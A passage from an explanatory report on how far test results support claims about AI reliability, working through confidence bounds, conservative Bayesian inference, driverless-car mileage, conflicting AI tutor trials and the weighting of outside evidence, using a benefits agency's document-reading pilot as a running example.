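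Britain has left the EU and does not have to adopt the directive. Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which has no equivalent of Article 10, an injured person there still has to prove the defect. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, is reviewing the Act and opened a consultation in October 2026. If the maker's defence relies on the product's own log, a claimant in an English court may also face the presumption that computers work properly.

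## How far a run of test results supports a claim of reliability

Legal rules for AI often require testing but seldom specify how many successful tests are enough. Statisticians can calculate exactly what level of reliability a run of results supports, but the answer depends on assumptions about the tests and, in some methods, on what the assessor believed beforehand.

In the benefits agency's pilot, the system read 60 of the agency's own files and made no errors. The agency will accept an error rate of at most 5%.

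### Sixty files without an error

Suppose the agency picked the 60 files at random, and an error on one file makes an error on another no more or less likely. If the system errs on a fraction *x* of all files, it gets any one file right with probability 1 − *x*, and all 60 right with probability (1 − *x*)⁶⁰. A system with a 5% error rate would complete the pilot without an error 4.6% of the time, and one with a 1% error rate would do so 55% of the time.

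Analysts usually summarise such a result with the 95% upper confidence bound, which is the error rate at which a clean run would have had a 5% chance of occurring. Solving (1 − *x*)⁶⁰ = 0.05 gives *x* = 4.9%. The agency can therefore state with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most 4.9%, just inside its limit. With 58 clean files, the bound would have been slightly above the limit.

The rule of three approximates the bound as 3/*n*, which gives 3/60 = 5% for the pilot. The rule works because taking logarithms turns (1 − *x*)ⁿ = 0.05 into *n* ln(1 − *x*) ≈ −3, and for small *x*, ln(1 − *x*) is close to −*x*. By the same rule, a drug that has caused no serious reaction in 1,500 patients probably causes one in fewer than 1 patient in 500. The rule applies only to a run with no failures. If the system had made one error in the pilot, the bound would have been 7.7%, and the agency would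 have needed 93 files in total, with no further errors, to bring it back to 5%.

The 95% in "95% confidence" describes the method. If people used this method repeatedly, the bound they calculated would be at or above the true error rate at least 95% of the time. This doesn't mean that a particular system has a 95% chance of meeting the limit, because the calculation doesn't consider how likely the system was to meet it before the test. Suppose an office tested only systems with a 10% error rate. About one in 560 would get through 60 files without an error, and the office could claim 95% confidence that each of those met the limit, although none of them would.

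The confidence level is also a choice, and it makes a large difference to the claim. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, note that 95% and 99% are common levels but that the car industry sometimes uses 50% for vehicle components. The same 60 files support all of these claims:

| Confidence level | Upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.1% |
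| 95% | 4.9% |
| 99% | 7.4% |

A vendor could honestly advertise the 1.1% figure as long as it mentioned the confidence level, which few buyers would think to question.

Choosing a vendor by its pilot results can also be misleading. If 20 vendors each brought the agency a system with a 5% error rate, there would be a 61% chance that at least one would complete its pilot without errors. The calculation for that vendor would be the same as before, but an agency that chose the vendor because of its pilot should have much less confidence in the result.

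### Starting from a prior

To calculate the probability that the system meets the limit, the agency has to start from a prior, which gives a weight to each possible error rate. It then applies Bayes' rule, multiplying each weight by the chance of a clean run at that error rate and rescaling the results so that they add up to 100%.

The simplest choice is a uniform prior, which treats every error rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After *n* clean files, the probability that the error rate is at most *L* is then 1 − (1 − *L*)ⁿ⁺¹. For the pilot this is 1 − 0.95⁶¹, or 95.6%. This resembles the earlier result, but it is a probability about this system rather than about a method. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) warn that the two kinds of confidence have radically different meanings, even though people base decisions on both.

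Even a 95.6% chance that the system meets the limit gives fairly weak assurance about any particular batch of work. On the same prior, the chance that it also gets all of the next 50 files right is 61/111, or 55%.

A uniform prior implies a 50% chance that the system gets most files wrong, which nobody at the agency believes, and only a 5% chance that it meets the limit, so it isn't neutral. Suppose that one of the managers has worked with several similar systems and expects an error rate of about 8%, about as firmly as if she had already seen 8 errors in 100 files. (Her prior is a beta distribution with parameters 8 and 92.) Before the test, she gives the system a 12% chance of meeting the limit, which is higher than the 5% under the uniform prior. But after the 60 clean files she is only 54% sure that the system meets it, compared with 95.6% under the uniform prior.

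This is because the uniform prior puts nine-tenths of its weight on error rates above 10%, and a clean run almost completely rules those out, leaving little probability on unacceptable error rates. The manager's doubts are mostly about rates between 5% and 10%, and 60 clean files are much weaker evidence against those.

The two calculations would agree more closely if the data contained more errors. If the system had read 6,000 files and made 180 errors, both would give a probability above 99.9%, because the data would show that the rate was close to 3% whatever the prior. A short run without failures shows that the error rate is probably low, but gives hardly any information about how low, so the result still depends heavily on the prior. Assessors of safety-critical systems are nearly always in this position, because those systems are supposed to fail very rarely.

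### Conservative Bayesian inference

Few people could honestly say how likely they think each possible error rate is. Zhao and colleagues argue that an assessor who is forced to do so will add assumptions that the evidence doesn't justify, and that these can make the conclusion dangerously optimistic. Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to specify much less. Engineers first developed it for systems such as nuclear protection software, and Zhao and colleagues extended it to systems that sometimes fail in testing.

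The assessor supplies only a partial prior: a goal ε for the error rate and a probability θ that the system meets it. For example, a manager might be 50% sure that the error rate is no more than 1%. Infinitely many full priors are consistent with that statement. The method finds the one that, after the test results are in, gives the least confidence that the error rate is within the required limit *L*.

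For a run without failures, the worst prior has just two points:

- All of the probability θ sits exactly at ε. Of all the error rates that meet the goal, this is the one least likely to produce a clean run, so the clean run does as little as possible to support the goal.
- The remaining 1 − θ sits just above *L*. Of all the error rates that break the limit, this is the one most likely to produce a clean run, so the bad possibilities survive the test as well as they can.

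The worst prior puts nothing between ε and *L*, because any probability there would count towards meeting the limit. Bayes' rule then gives the lowest confidence that the assessor can have after *n* clean tests:

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *L*)ⁿ]

For the agency, ε is 1%, *L* is 5% and *n* is 60. The result depends heavily on θ:

| θ | Confidence in the 5% limit after 60 clean files | Clean files needed for 95% confidence |
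|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 57% | 125 |
| 0.5 | 92% | 72 |
| 0.9 | 99% | 19 |

Each clean file multiplies the odds that the system meets the limit by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04. Sixty clean files multiply the odds by almost 12, whatever θ was at the start.

The managers may not need to agree on θ. In the contract example earlier, the costs of the two mistakes put the decision threshold at 67%. The formula gives more than 67% for any θ above about 14%, so a manager who is 20% sure of the goal and a colleague who is 80% sure should both deploy the system, if the pilot is all they have to go on. (They also have the vendor's test and the outside study, and combining those with the pilot is a separate problem.)

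### What a single error does

The worst case changes when the system makes an error. Suppose the pilot had contained one error, and that no system of this kind could have an error rate below 0.1%. Some lower limit is essential because, without one, all the good systems could be perfect under the worst prior. A single error would then rule them out, and the guaranteed confidence would be zero.

The least favourable assumption about a good system is now that it is extremely good, because an error in only 60 files would then be very unlikely. The worst prior therefore assigns the probability θ to an error rate of 0.1% instead of 1%. With θ at 0.9, the manager's confidence in the 5% limit would be 78% instead of 99%, lower than before the test. With θ at 0.5, it would be 28% instead of 92%.

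A manager could object that this drop is too large, because good systems are much more likely to err on one file in 150 than on one in 1,000. The partial prior doesn't include that belief. If the manager can support it with evidence, adding it will make the result less pessimistic.

### Driverless cars

When the acceptable failure rate is tiny, it takes a very long run of tests to show that a system meets it. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate was no higher. If *R* is the probability of getting through one mile without a death, *C* is the confidence level and *n* is the number of miles, then *C* = 1 − *R*ⁿ, and so *n* = ln(1 − *C*)/ln(*R*). This gives 275 million miles, as does the rule of three. A fleet of 100 cars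 driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

That minimum assumes the cars kill nobody. If their death rate were similar to that of human drivers, estimating it to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles of driving, which would take the same fleet some 400 years. Injuries are about 70 times more common than deaths, so a few million miles without an injury would be enough to support a claim that the cars injure people no more often than human drivers do.

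Zhao and colleagues repeated the first calculation with a partial prior. Their goal was a car 100 times safer than a human driver, and the required limit was still the human death rate. An assessor who was 90% sure the car met this goal would need 69 million death-free miles to be 95% confident that it met the limit. One who was only 10% sure would need 476 million, far more than under the classical method.

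The optimistic case does require fewer test miles, but most of the final confidence was assumed before any driving. Anyone who is 90% sure that a car is 100 times safer than a human driver is already at least 90% sure that it is as safe as one. The 69 million miles only raise that figure from 90% to 95%.

If the assessor is 90% sure of the goal, a single death would raise the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, with no further deaths. That figure also depends heavily on the lowest death rate thought possible, which Zhao and colleagues set at one in a million billion miles to allow for such things as a burst tyre. If that floor were one in a thousand billion miles, the requirement would be about 0.9 billion miles.

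Waymo, the largest operator of driverless taxis in the United States, now has enough miles to make the comparison practical. Its cars had driven over 220 million miles without a driver by March 2026, as Quartz (2026) reports, and more than 270 million by June, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. But its cars have been involved in fatal crashes. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes one in September 2025, in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and was killed by another car, whose driver fled.

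The human death rate counts deaths regardless of fault, so leaving out that death would bias the comparison, even though few people would blame the Waymo for it. One death raises the classical requirement from 275 million miles to about 435 million. Waymo's miles also come from city streets it has mapped, while the human rate covers every kind of road.

The evidence on ordinary crashes is much stronger, because there are more of them. Jacobs, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, describes an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study of roughly 50 million miles. Waymo's cars had 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles, or about 64 in all, compared with about 200 for human drivers over the same distance. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large, though differences in the roads they drove on may explain some of it. Half of Waymo's crashes were on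 streets with speed limits under 25 miles an hour, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes.

In Atlanta, Waymo (2026) found a statistically significant 86% reduction in injury crashes after 5.4 million miles. Over that distance, however, human drivers would be expected to have only about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries, and about 30% of the time they would have none. A record of zero such crashes would therefore be weak evidence that Waymo's cars are better than human drivers at avoiding them.

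### When the tests resemble each other

All these calculations treat each test as separate evidence, but the agency's 60 files might not be independent. They could all come from one quiet week when the claims were simple, or the clerk who marked the answers might make the same mistake about a benefit rule as the system. Once the system had passed the first few files, it would probably pass the rest, whatever its true error rate.

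Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, let the assessor be unsure whether test results are independent. Their model has two unknowns, the failure probability *x* and the probability λ (lambda) that a failure follows another failure. If λ equals *x*, the results are independent. If λ is higher than *x*, failures cluster, and so do successes. If λ is 1, every result repeats the first, so a system that fails one time in ten would have a 90% chance of passing a million tests in a row.

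The pair added this doubt to the partial prior in Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*. Let φ (phi) be the assessor's probability that the results are positively correlated, meaning that each one tends to resemble the one before. (Negative correlation, where successes and failures tend to alternate, makes almost no difference to a clean run, so it is left out here.) As long as θ and φ together don't exceed 1, the lowest confidence after *n* clean tests becomes:

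θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ − φ)(1 − *L*)ⁿ + φ(1 − *L*)]

The last term, φ(1 − *L*), doesn't shrink as the tests continue. Take the manager who is 50% sure of the 1% goal, and suppose that she also sees a 5% chance that the results are correlated:

| Clean files | Confidence if the results are surely independent | Confidence with a 5% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 92% | 80% |
| 200 | Over 99% | 59% |
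| 500 | Over 99% | 6% |

If she allows for the doubt, her guaranteed confidence peaks at about 80%, near the 70th file, and then declines, so no number of clean files would bring it to 95%.

A system could look less reliable because it kept succeeding. If results are independent, a system with a 1% error rate has less than a 1% chance of reading 500 files without a mistake. But if the results all repeat each other, even a system whose error rate is above the acceptable limit could read all 500 correctly with a probability of nearly 95%. In the worst case, as the run gets longer, the most plausible remaining explanation is that something is wrong with the test.

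The decline depends on the assumption that the good system errs at exactly 1%. If the manager were 50% sure that the system made no errors, her confidence would never fall, but it would level off at 91%. Salako and Zhao find the same pattern for nuclear protection software, which can be simple enough to be free of faults. AI systems are almost never that simple, so their assessors usually can't justify assuming a substantial chance of no errors.

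Very small doubts can matter when the required failure rate is low. In one example, software passes 100,000 tests in a row. An assessor who is certain that the tests are independent can be 99% confident that the software fails less than once in 21,000 uses. If the assessor has a 0.35% doubt about independence, that bound rises to one failure in ten uses.

An occasional failure can help, because it shows that the results don't all repeat each other and that the marking can detect a mistake. Confidence can then approach 100%, although this takes far more tests than it would with an unbroken run of independent successes. But if the few failures are isolated and the assessor initially thought the results were at least as likely to be correlated as the system was to meet the goal, the guaranteed confidence is zero, however many successes follow.

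Other checks might solve the agency's problem, though more files of the same kind won't. The agency could draw files from different months and offices, have a second clerk mark them without seeing the first clerk's answers, and slip in some files with known overpayments to check that the marking catches a miss. Each would reduce φ, which at this point would help more than another hundred clean files.

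### Where θ comes from

Two numbers are easier to supply than a whole curve, but the conclusion depends heavily on them. Zhao and colleagues suggest looking at similar systems that passed similar checks and starting with the share that turned out to meet the goal after long use. The assessor should then lower that figure somewhat, in case the records are unreliable. For a car, much of the confidence could come from a simple safety subsystem that stops the vehicle and doesn't use machine learning, because engineers can verify it by conventional methods. Success in simulation can add to that confidence.

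A document reader usually has nothing comparable. The agency might learn that other offices had thoroughly tested ten such products and that four of them erred on no more than 1% of files. That suggests a θ of 0.4, or perhaps 0.3 to allow for products that failed early and left no record. At 0.3, the 60 clean files give 84% confidence in the 5% limit.

The pilot must not influence θ. If a manager sees 60 clean files, raises θ from 0.3 to 0.6 and then puts the same files into the formula, she has counted them twice. Writing θ down before the test prevents this, and makes it harder for someone who wants the contract to go ahead to choose a θ that gives the answer they want.

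θ is still subjective. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, list how best to obtain partial priors from different kinds of evidence as an open question. The method guarantees only that the conclusion is no more optimistic than the assessor's stated beliefs and the model allow. If θ is too high, a result described as conservative will also be too high.

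### No prior is cautious about everything

Zhao and colleagues show that an assessor can't use one pessimistic prior for every question, because the worst case depends on what the assessor wants to know.

The agency might ask what average error rate to expect, instead of how likely the system is to meet the limit. For a manager who is 50% sure of the 1% goal, the worst prior then puts the other 50% at an error rate of about 3.1%. A higher rate would raise the expected error rate more if true, but the clean pilot would make it less believable, and these two effects balance at 3.1%. The worst expected error rate is then 1.45%.

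If the manager used the same prior to judge the 5% limit, she would be 100% sure that the system met it, because both of the prior's points, 1% and 3.1%, are below 5%. The correct worst case for that question gives 92%. The opposite mistake, using the prior with its second point at 5% to estimate the expected error rate, is milder, but the result of 1.3% is still too low. Using the wrong worst case always errs towards optimism, since by definition no permitted prior is more pessimistic than the right one.

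Salako and Muhammad extend the method to estimate the chance that software will handle a given number of future uses without a failure. They compare a full uniform prior with a partial version that keeps only the probabilities that the failure rate is below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, or above one in 10,000. To be 99% sure that the software would handle the next 46 uses without a failure, an assessor with the full prior needs 4,602 failure-free tests. An assessor with the partial prior needs 46,861. Across the other claims and cut-off points they tried, the number needed with the partial prior ranges from about 39,000 to 52,000.

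The two assessors agree on everything in the partial prior. The first needs only a tenth as many tests because the uniform prior is flat between the points that the partial prior specifies, and people usually choose that shape for convenience.

### Why testing can't establish very high reliability

The number of tests grows in proportion to the reliability that someone wants to show. At 95% confidence, with no failures, the classical method requires:

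| Highest acceptable failure probability | Failure-free tests needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1.09 in 100 million (deaths per mile) | 275 million |

The later rows are daunting for software as well as for cars. An AI system that reads documents can get through 30,000 files quickly and cheaply, but someone has to know the right answer for every file. A clerk who took ten minutes over each would need 5,000 hours. If the clerk also made a mistake on one file in 50, the marking would be far too inaccurate to confirm an error rate of one in 10,000.

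A partial prior can reduce the number of tests needed, but it can't support a claim stricter than the goal it covers. An assessor whose only prior belief is about whether the error rate is below 1% can never conclude that it is below 0.5%, even after a million clean files. To support a very strict target, the assessor needs a prior belief about a goal at least as strict, and very strong evidence for that belief. Zhao and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows how to justify strong enough prior beliefs about the safety levels that people want from driverless cars.

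Doubts about the test itself also limit what its results can support. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in a report for the British government's defence laboratory, call such doubts "defeaters". Some are reasons to think a claim is false, while others, such as poor test coverage, only undermine the support for it. A statistical confidence figure normally leaves defeaters out, so they want assessors to list them beside the figure and deal with each one. They concede that how to combine the doubts and the figure into a single number is still a research topic. A calculated confidence of 99.99% means little to someone who sees a 2% chance that the test missed a whole class of files.

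Engineers often avoid the problem by requiring less reliability of each component. At the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, the target for the main, software-based protection system was no more than one failure per 1,000 demands. A separate hardwired system, with a target of one in 10,000, served as a backup. If the two fail independently, both will fail together about once in 10 million demands. Showing that rate directly would take some 30 million tests without a failure. But testing each system alone can't establish that they fail independently, because the same cause might defeat both.

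## What to do when results conflict or come from another task

So far the benefits agency has relied only on its pilot. It also has the vendor's test, which found errors in 3% of 1,000 files, and the outside study, which found errors in 12% of another agency's 200 files. Both figures could be right. Statisticians have good methods for combining results, but someone has to judge how similar the studies are, and that judgment often matters more than the arithmetic. For example, three randomised trials of AI tutors, all reported in 2026, had results ranging from a clear gain to a clear loss.

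### Three trials of AI tutors

Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial with 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classrooms in Sierra Leone. Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly chose half the classrooms to use Google's Gemini in half of their mathematics lessons for eight weeks. Teachers planned these lessons, put students in pairs to work with the tutor, and led a discussion afterwards. An outside firm, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote and ran the tests. Students in the Gemini classrooms gained 0.26 standard deviations more than the others, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.49. (A standard deviation measures how widely students' scores are spread. A gain of 0.26 would move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile.)

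The Tennessee trial was longer and found a much smaller gain. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) followed 18 middle schools for two years. In each school, they randomly chose one or two of the three grades to use Khan Academy, a website for practising mathematics, in daily remedial sessions. Its AI tutor, Khanmigo, was one click away and gave hints instead of answers. Scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year.

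At the University of Maryland, Jing Liu and colleagues randomly assigned 30 instructors to teach with or without an AI study assistant on their course website. Final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower in sections with the assistant than in other sections of the same courses. Playtech's *AI la facultate* reports this difference as 4.12 points out of 100, among 1,353 students. Across all 2,379 students in the trial, the estimated loss was 2.88 points, which was not statistically significant at the 5% level.

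### Why sound trials disagree

The students used the tutors very differently. Classes in Sierra Leone averaged about 15 hours with Gemini because teachers had built it into lessons. In Tennessee, 96% of students tried Khanmigo, but the median student messaged it on only a third of the days they practised. At Maryland, only about 15% of the students with access ever opened the assistant, and nearly three-quarters of their requests were for direct answers, explanations or solutions.

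The comparison groups differed too. Control classrooms in Sierra Leone, where qualified teachers are scarce, had ordinary lessons. In 14 of the 18 Tennessee schools, control groups used other practice software at least some of the time. Oreopoulos and Low point out that the gains resemble those from Khan Academy without an AI tutor, so the practice may explain all of them. *StudentBench* (2026) compared AI tutoring with human tutoring and found equivalent gains on the GRE, an American test for admission to graduate school. The same product could easily match a human tutor and beat an ordinary lesson but add nothing to good practice software.

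Part of the gap may come from differences in the students' starting skill. In Sierra Leone, the benefit rose by about 0.2 standard deviations for each additional standard deviation of starting math skill. Tennessee's remedial students began about two-thirds of a standard deviation below their district's average. If the Sierra Leone pattern held there, which is a big assumption, such students would gain about 0.13 standard deviations instead of 0.26.

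Measuring a different outcome can reverse a result. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning* (2026) describes a trial in a course on mathematical proof, in which students with early access to AI scored 2.6 points higher on homework. On a midterm exam without AI, their adjusted scores were 2.5 points lower, though chance could explain that difference. A vendor and a critic could each accurately quote the result that suits them.

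The product can also change during a trial. Google released a new version of Gemini six weeks into the nine-week Sierra Leone trial, so the result reflects both versions. Khan Academy made Khanmigo open by default in January 2026, but message records show no detectable change in how often students used it.

The Maryland result is the hardest to explain by what the tool did. If the whole loss had fallen on the 15% of students who opened the assistant, each of them would have lost about 28 points out of 100, which is implausible. In Maryland Today's *Study Suggests More Guidance Needed in Use of AI* (2026), the university's provost, Jennifer King Rice, suggests that offering the assistant signalled that AI was acceptable, and that students then turned to other AI tools. That is possible, but there were only 30 instructors, and final grades depend on how strictly each one marks. If stricter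 instructors happened to be in the group offered the assistant, that could also explain part of the loss.

Finally, people choose which figure to repeat. Oreopoulos and Low estimate that a full year of active participation in the second year would have raised scores by 0.14 standard deviations. Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, writes of that figure in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, "That's the number I want to anchor on." The estimate is legitimate, and Khan explains what it means. But a school can't guarantee full participation, so 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations is a better forecast of its gain from adopting the program.

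### Choosing a reference class

Suppose a fourth school is considering an AI tutor. It needs a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to its own to base a forecast on. The class could be every trial of an AI tutor, only trials in schools, or only those in which a teacher directed the work. The trials in a narrower class resemble the school's case more closely, but there are fewer of them, and a class that is narrowed far enough contains none.

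The school should pick the features that define the class before it looks at the results, and it should have a reason to think each one affects learning. How students come to use the tutor is an obvious candidate, and trials outside the original three give it some support. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), instructors designed the AI tools for their own courses, and scores on assessments taken without AI rose by 0.32 standard deviations. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment in the Tennessee district. The results were most encouraging when the AI was part of the practice routine, though these were only marginally significant.

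Other evidence fits less well with the idea that structured use helps. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) gave some of their 334 university students unrestricted access to an AI tutor and made others read independently first. Students with access scored 0.23 standard deviations higher than those with only a textbook, and unrestricted access worked better than making students read first. But in an earlier experiment that Oreopoulos and Low discuss, high school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did worse on later exams, while a version limited to tutoring avoided the harm. The school can therefore reasonably treat the benefit of structured use as a hypothesis, but not as an established rule.

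### Pooling the trials

Once it has a reference class, the school can combine the trials. Random-effects pooling allows the true effect to differ from one setting to another:

1. Write down each trial's estimate and its standard error *s*, which measures the uncertainty from having tested a limited number of students or classes. For Sierra Leone these are 0.26 and about 0.12.
2. Estimate τ (tau), the standard deviation of the true effects across settings, from how much further apart the results are than sampling error would put them.
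3. Average the estimates, giving each a weight of 1/(*s*² + τ²). If τ is zero, the most precise trials dominate. If τ is large, every trial counts about equally.
4. Calculate a prediction interval, which is the range in which the effect in a *new* setting will probably fall.

Many summaries stop at the third step and report a confidence interval for the average effect. That interval shrinks as trials accumulate, even if the effects vary widely between schools. A school needs the prediction interval, because its own effect may be far from the average.

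The tutor trials differ so much that equal weights are a fair shortcut. Taking 0.07 for Tennessee, the three effects have an average of −0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.32. A 95% prediction interval for the result of another such trial is the average plus or minus 4.3 × 0.32 × √(1 + 1/3). (The multiplier is 4.3 because there are only three trials. With a large number it would be about 2.)

The table also includes the trial at 19 universities, the trial by Fischer and colleagues, and *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), which found a gain of 0.33 in science among British students preparing for GCSE exams.

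| Trials in the reference class | Average effect | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone, Tennessee, Maryland | −0.01 | −1.6 to +1.6 |
| Those three and the three others | +0.14 | −0.60 to +0.88 |
| All of these except Maryland | +0.24 | −0.08 to +0.56 |

The first interval is too wide to be of any use. The best one-to-one programs with human tutors raise scores by about a third of a standard deviation, so we could already expect an AI tutor's effect to fall between −1.6 and +1.6. The average of −0.01 is misleading because it looks like a finding that AI tutors make no difference.

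The other two rows show how much depends on whether the Maryland trial is included. A school could leave it out because it plans to build the tutor into lessons, but not because the result was bad. It might then have to leave out the Tennessee trial too, since students there also used the tutor very little. The six trials aren't a systematic sample, and some are weaker than others. In the GCSE trial, 31% of the students who took the first test did not take the second, and the share was higher in the control group.

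### What a fourth school should assume

The school probably has too few classes to settle the matter with its own trial. If it had eight and copied the Sierra Leone design, its standard error would be about 0.29, compared with 0.12 for 48 classrooms. Its 95% confidence interval would extend more than half a standard deviation either side of the estimate, which is too wide to tell the Sierra Leone gain from the Maryland loss. Unlike the agency, which can mark another hundred files if it wants more evidence, the school can't find another forty classes, so it has to rely on other people's results.

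If the school plans only to give students a login, it should assume no benefit. In the two trials where use was largely voluntary, few students used the tutor much. One trial found a small gain, which the AI may not have caused, and the other found a loss. If teachers will build the tutor into lessons, the school can reasonably assume a small gain. A forecast as high as 0.26 would be hard to defend for a school that already has good teachers and practice software, because Sierra Leone's control classrooms probably had less of both.

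A limited trial would also risk fairly little. Oreopoulos and Low estimate that the Tennessee program costs roughly $15 per student per year, and a school can stop using the tutor at the end of term. Within a few weeks, the school can also learn whether students use the tutor and what they ask it. That would show whether use at the school was starting to resemble use in Sierra Leone or Maryland, though it would not measure learning.

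### Discounting evidence from elsewhere

The benefits agency has a similar problem, but it wants to know about one system in one office. It can count each file in its own pilot fully and each file from elsewhere as a fraction of a local file. With a weight of one-tenth, the outside study's 200 files and 24 errors count as 20 files and 2.4 errors.

The agency then applies Bayes' rule, as it did for the pilot. A uniform prior is a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 1. Each error adds one to the first parameter and each correct file adds one to the second, so the pilot alone gives 1 and 61. The discounted outside study adds 2.4 and 17.6, making the totals 3.4 and 78.6. The agency's confidence that the system meets its limit is the share of this distribution at or below a 5% error rate.

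The confidence is about 96% if the outside study gets no weight, about 70% if it gets a weight of 0.10, and under 1% if it gets full weight. Managers who agree on every fact about the tests could therefore still reach opposite decisions. In the contract example, where the decision threshold was 67%, they would deploy the system at a weight of 0.10 and withhold it at 0.12, and few people could explain why they preferred one of those weights to the other.

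The vendor's test makes matters more complicated:

| Weight on the outside study | No weight on the vendor's test | One-tenth | Full weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 96% | Over 99% |
| One-tenth | 70% | 86% | Over 99% |
| Full | Under 1% | 2% | 87% |

Giving both tests the same weight favours the vendor, whose test was five times as large. At one-tenth weight, the vendor's test counts as 100 files, more than the pilot, while the outside study counts as 20. At full weight, the vendor's test raises the agency's confidence from under 1% to 87%, even if the outside study also gets full weight.

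The weight is therefore also a default, and often a hidden one, because an analyst can set it without having to write it down or defend it. An analyst who ignores the outside study "because it isn't our data" has given it a weight of zero, which favours the system. One who counts all the files together has assumed that files from different offices are interchangeable.

### How to justify a weight

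One way to weight the outside study's files is by how much the system's error rate varies between offices. Let *e* be the error rate in the study, *n* its number of files, and *d* the typical difference between two offices' true error rates, measured as a standard deviation. The study's sampling variance is *v* = *e*(1 − *e*)/*n*. As an estimate of the error rate on the agency's own files, the study's result has a variance of about *v* + *d*², so each of its files counts as *v*/(*v* + *d*²) of a local one.

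For the outside study, *v* is 0.12 × 0.88/200, or about 0.0005. The weight is about 0.10 if two offices typically differ by 7 percentage points, and 0.57 if they differ by 2. The agency could estimate *d* by asking the vendor for the system's error rates at other customers' offices, if someone other than the vendor had marked the files.

This formula also shows why a huge test from elsewhere may provide little evidence. If the vendor's files typically differed from the agency's by 2 points, its 1,000 files would count as about 68 local ones. A million would count as only about 73, because adding more of the vendor's files doesn't make them any more like the agency's. The formula is approximate, and it doesn't account for a vendor that ran several tests and published the best. That possibility calls for a further discount or a full list of the vendor's tests.

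The managers can also check a weight against the data. Giving the outside study full weight assumes that it has the same error rate as the pilot. If that were true, there would be about a 0.1% chance that all 24 errors would fall among the 200 outside files and none among the 60 pilot files. Either the offices differ or something went wrong in one of the tests, such as lenient marking in the pilot. In either case, adding the files together would be a mistake.

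It would be better to find out why the results differ. Suppose that 60 of the outside study's files were handwritten, that 18 of the 24 errors were on those files, and that the agency receives no handwritten claims. The other 140 files contain 6 errors, a rate of 4.3%. Adding them to the pilot at full weight would give the agency 88% confidence, without having to guess how much to discount them. But the agency should decide which kinds of file are irrelevant before it sees where the errors are, because removing the files with errors would make almost any bad result look better.

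Without such an explanation, the managers can at least set the weight in advance and repeat the calculation with other plausible values. The exact weight doesn't matter if the decision is the same across that range. But if the decision changes between weights of 0.10 and 0.12, the evidence doesn't settle the question, and someone has to take responsibility for the default.

### What an average score leaves out

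Everything so far has reduced each test to a single average. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an average hides what people most need to know before they hand work to an AI agent, meaning a system that carries out tasks by using tools such as a browser or a database. They use "reliability" for *how* an agent fails as distinct from how often, so their reliability scores are not success rates. They measure it on four dimensions, borrowed from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, with twelve metrics in all:

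| Dimension | Question | Main metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent do the same thing when it repeats a task? | Variation in outcomes, in the actions it takes and their order, and in cost |
| Robustness | Does it cope when conditions change? | Accuracy with faulty tools, altered data formats or reworded instructions, as a share of normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Does its stated confidence match its results? | Calibration, discrimination, and the Brier score, which combines them |
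| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how badly? | Share of tasks without a violation, and severity of violations |

The overall score averages the first three dimensions. The researchers report safety separately because an average could hide catastrophic actions by an agent that behaves well 99% of the time.

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general tasks that require web browsing and work with files. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, including refunds and changed bookings. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions in five ways, and made tools fail at random 20% of the time. They set the models' adjustable randomness to zero where they could, but the results still varied between runs.

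In the overall results of Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, agents' accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, but their reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. A more accurate agent can also be less reliable. One agent with an accuracy of 52.8% scores 0.73 for reliability, while another with 27.6% scores 0.76.

Some metrics within the total improved much more than others. Most agents handled faulty tools well, but many still had trouble when someone reworded the instructions. Recent models are better calibrated, which means that when they state 80% confidence, they are right closer to 80% of the time. They have made less progress on discrimination, the ability to be more confident about tasks they get right than about tasks they get wrong. An agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks and always states 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but nobody can use its confidence to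 find the failures. The most accurate agent in the tracker is close to this, with a discrimination score of 0.54, when guessing would give 0.50.

If a document reader's confidence separated good answers from bad ones, the benefits agency could send the doubtful files to clerks and accept the rest, and even a system with a 12% error rate might be useful. Otherwise, the clerks would have to check every file.

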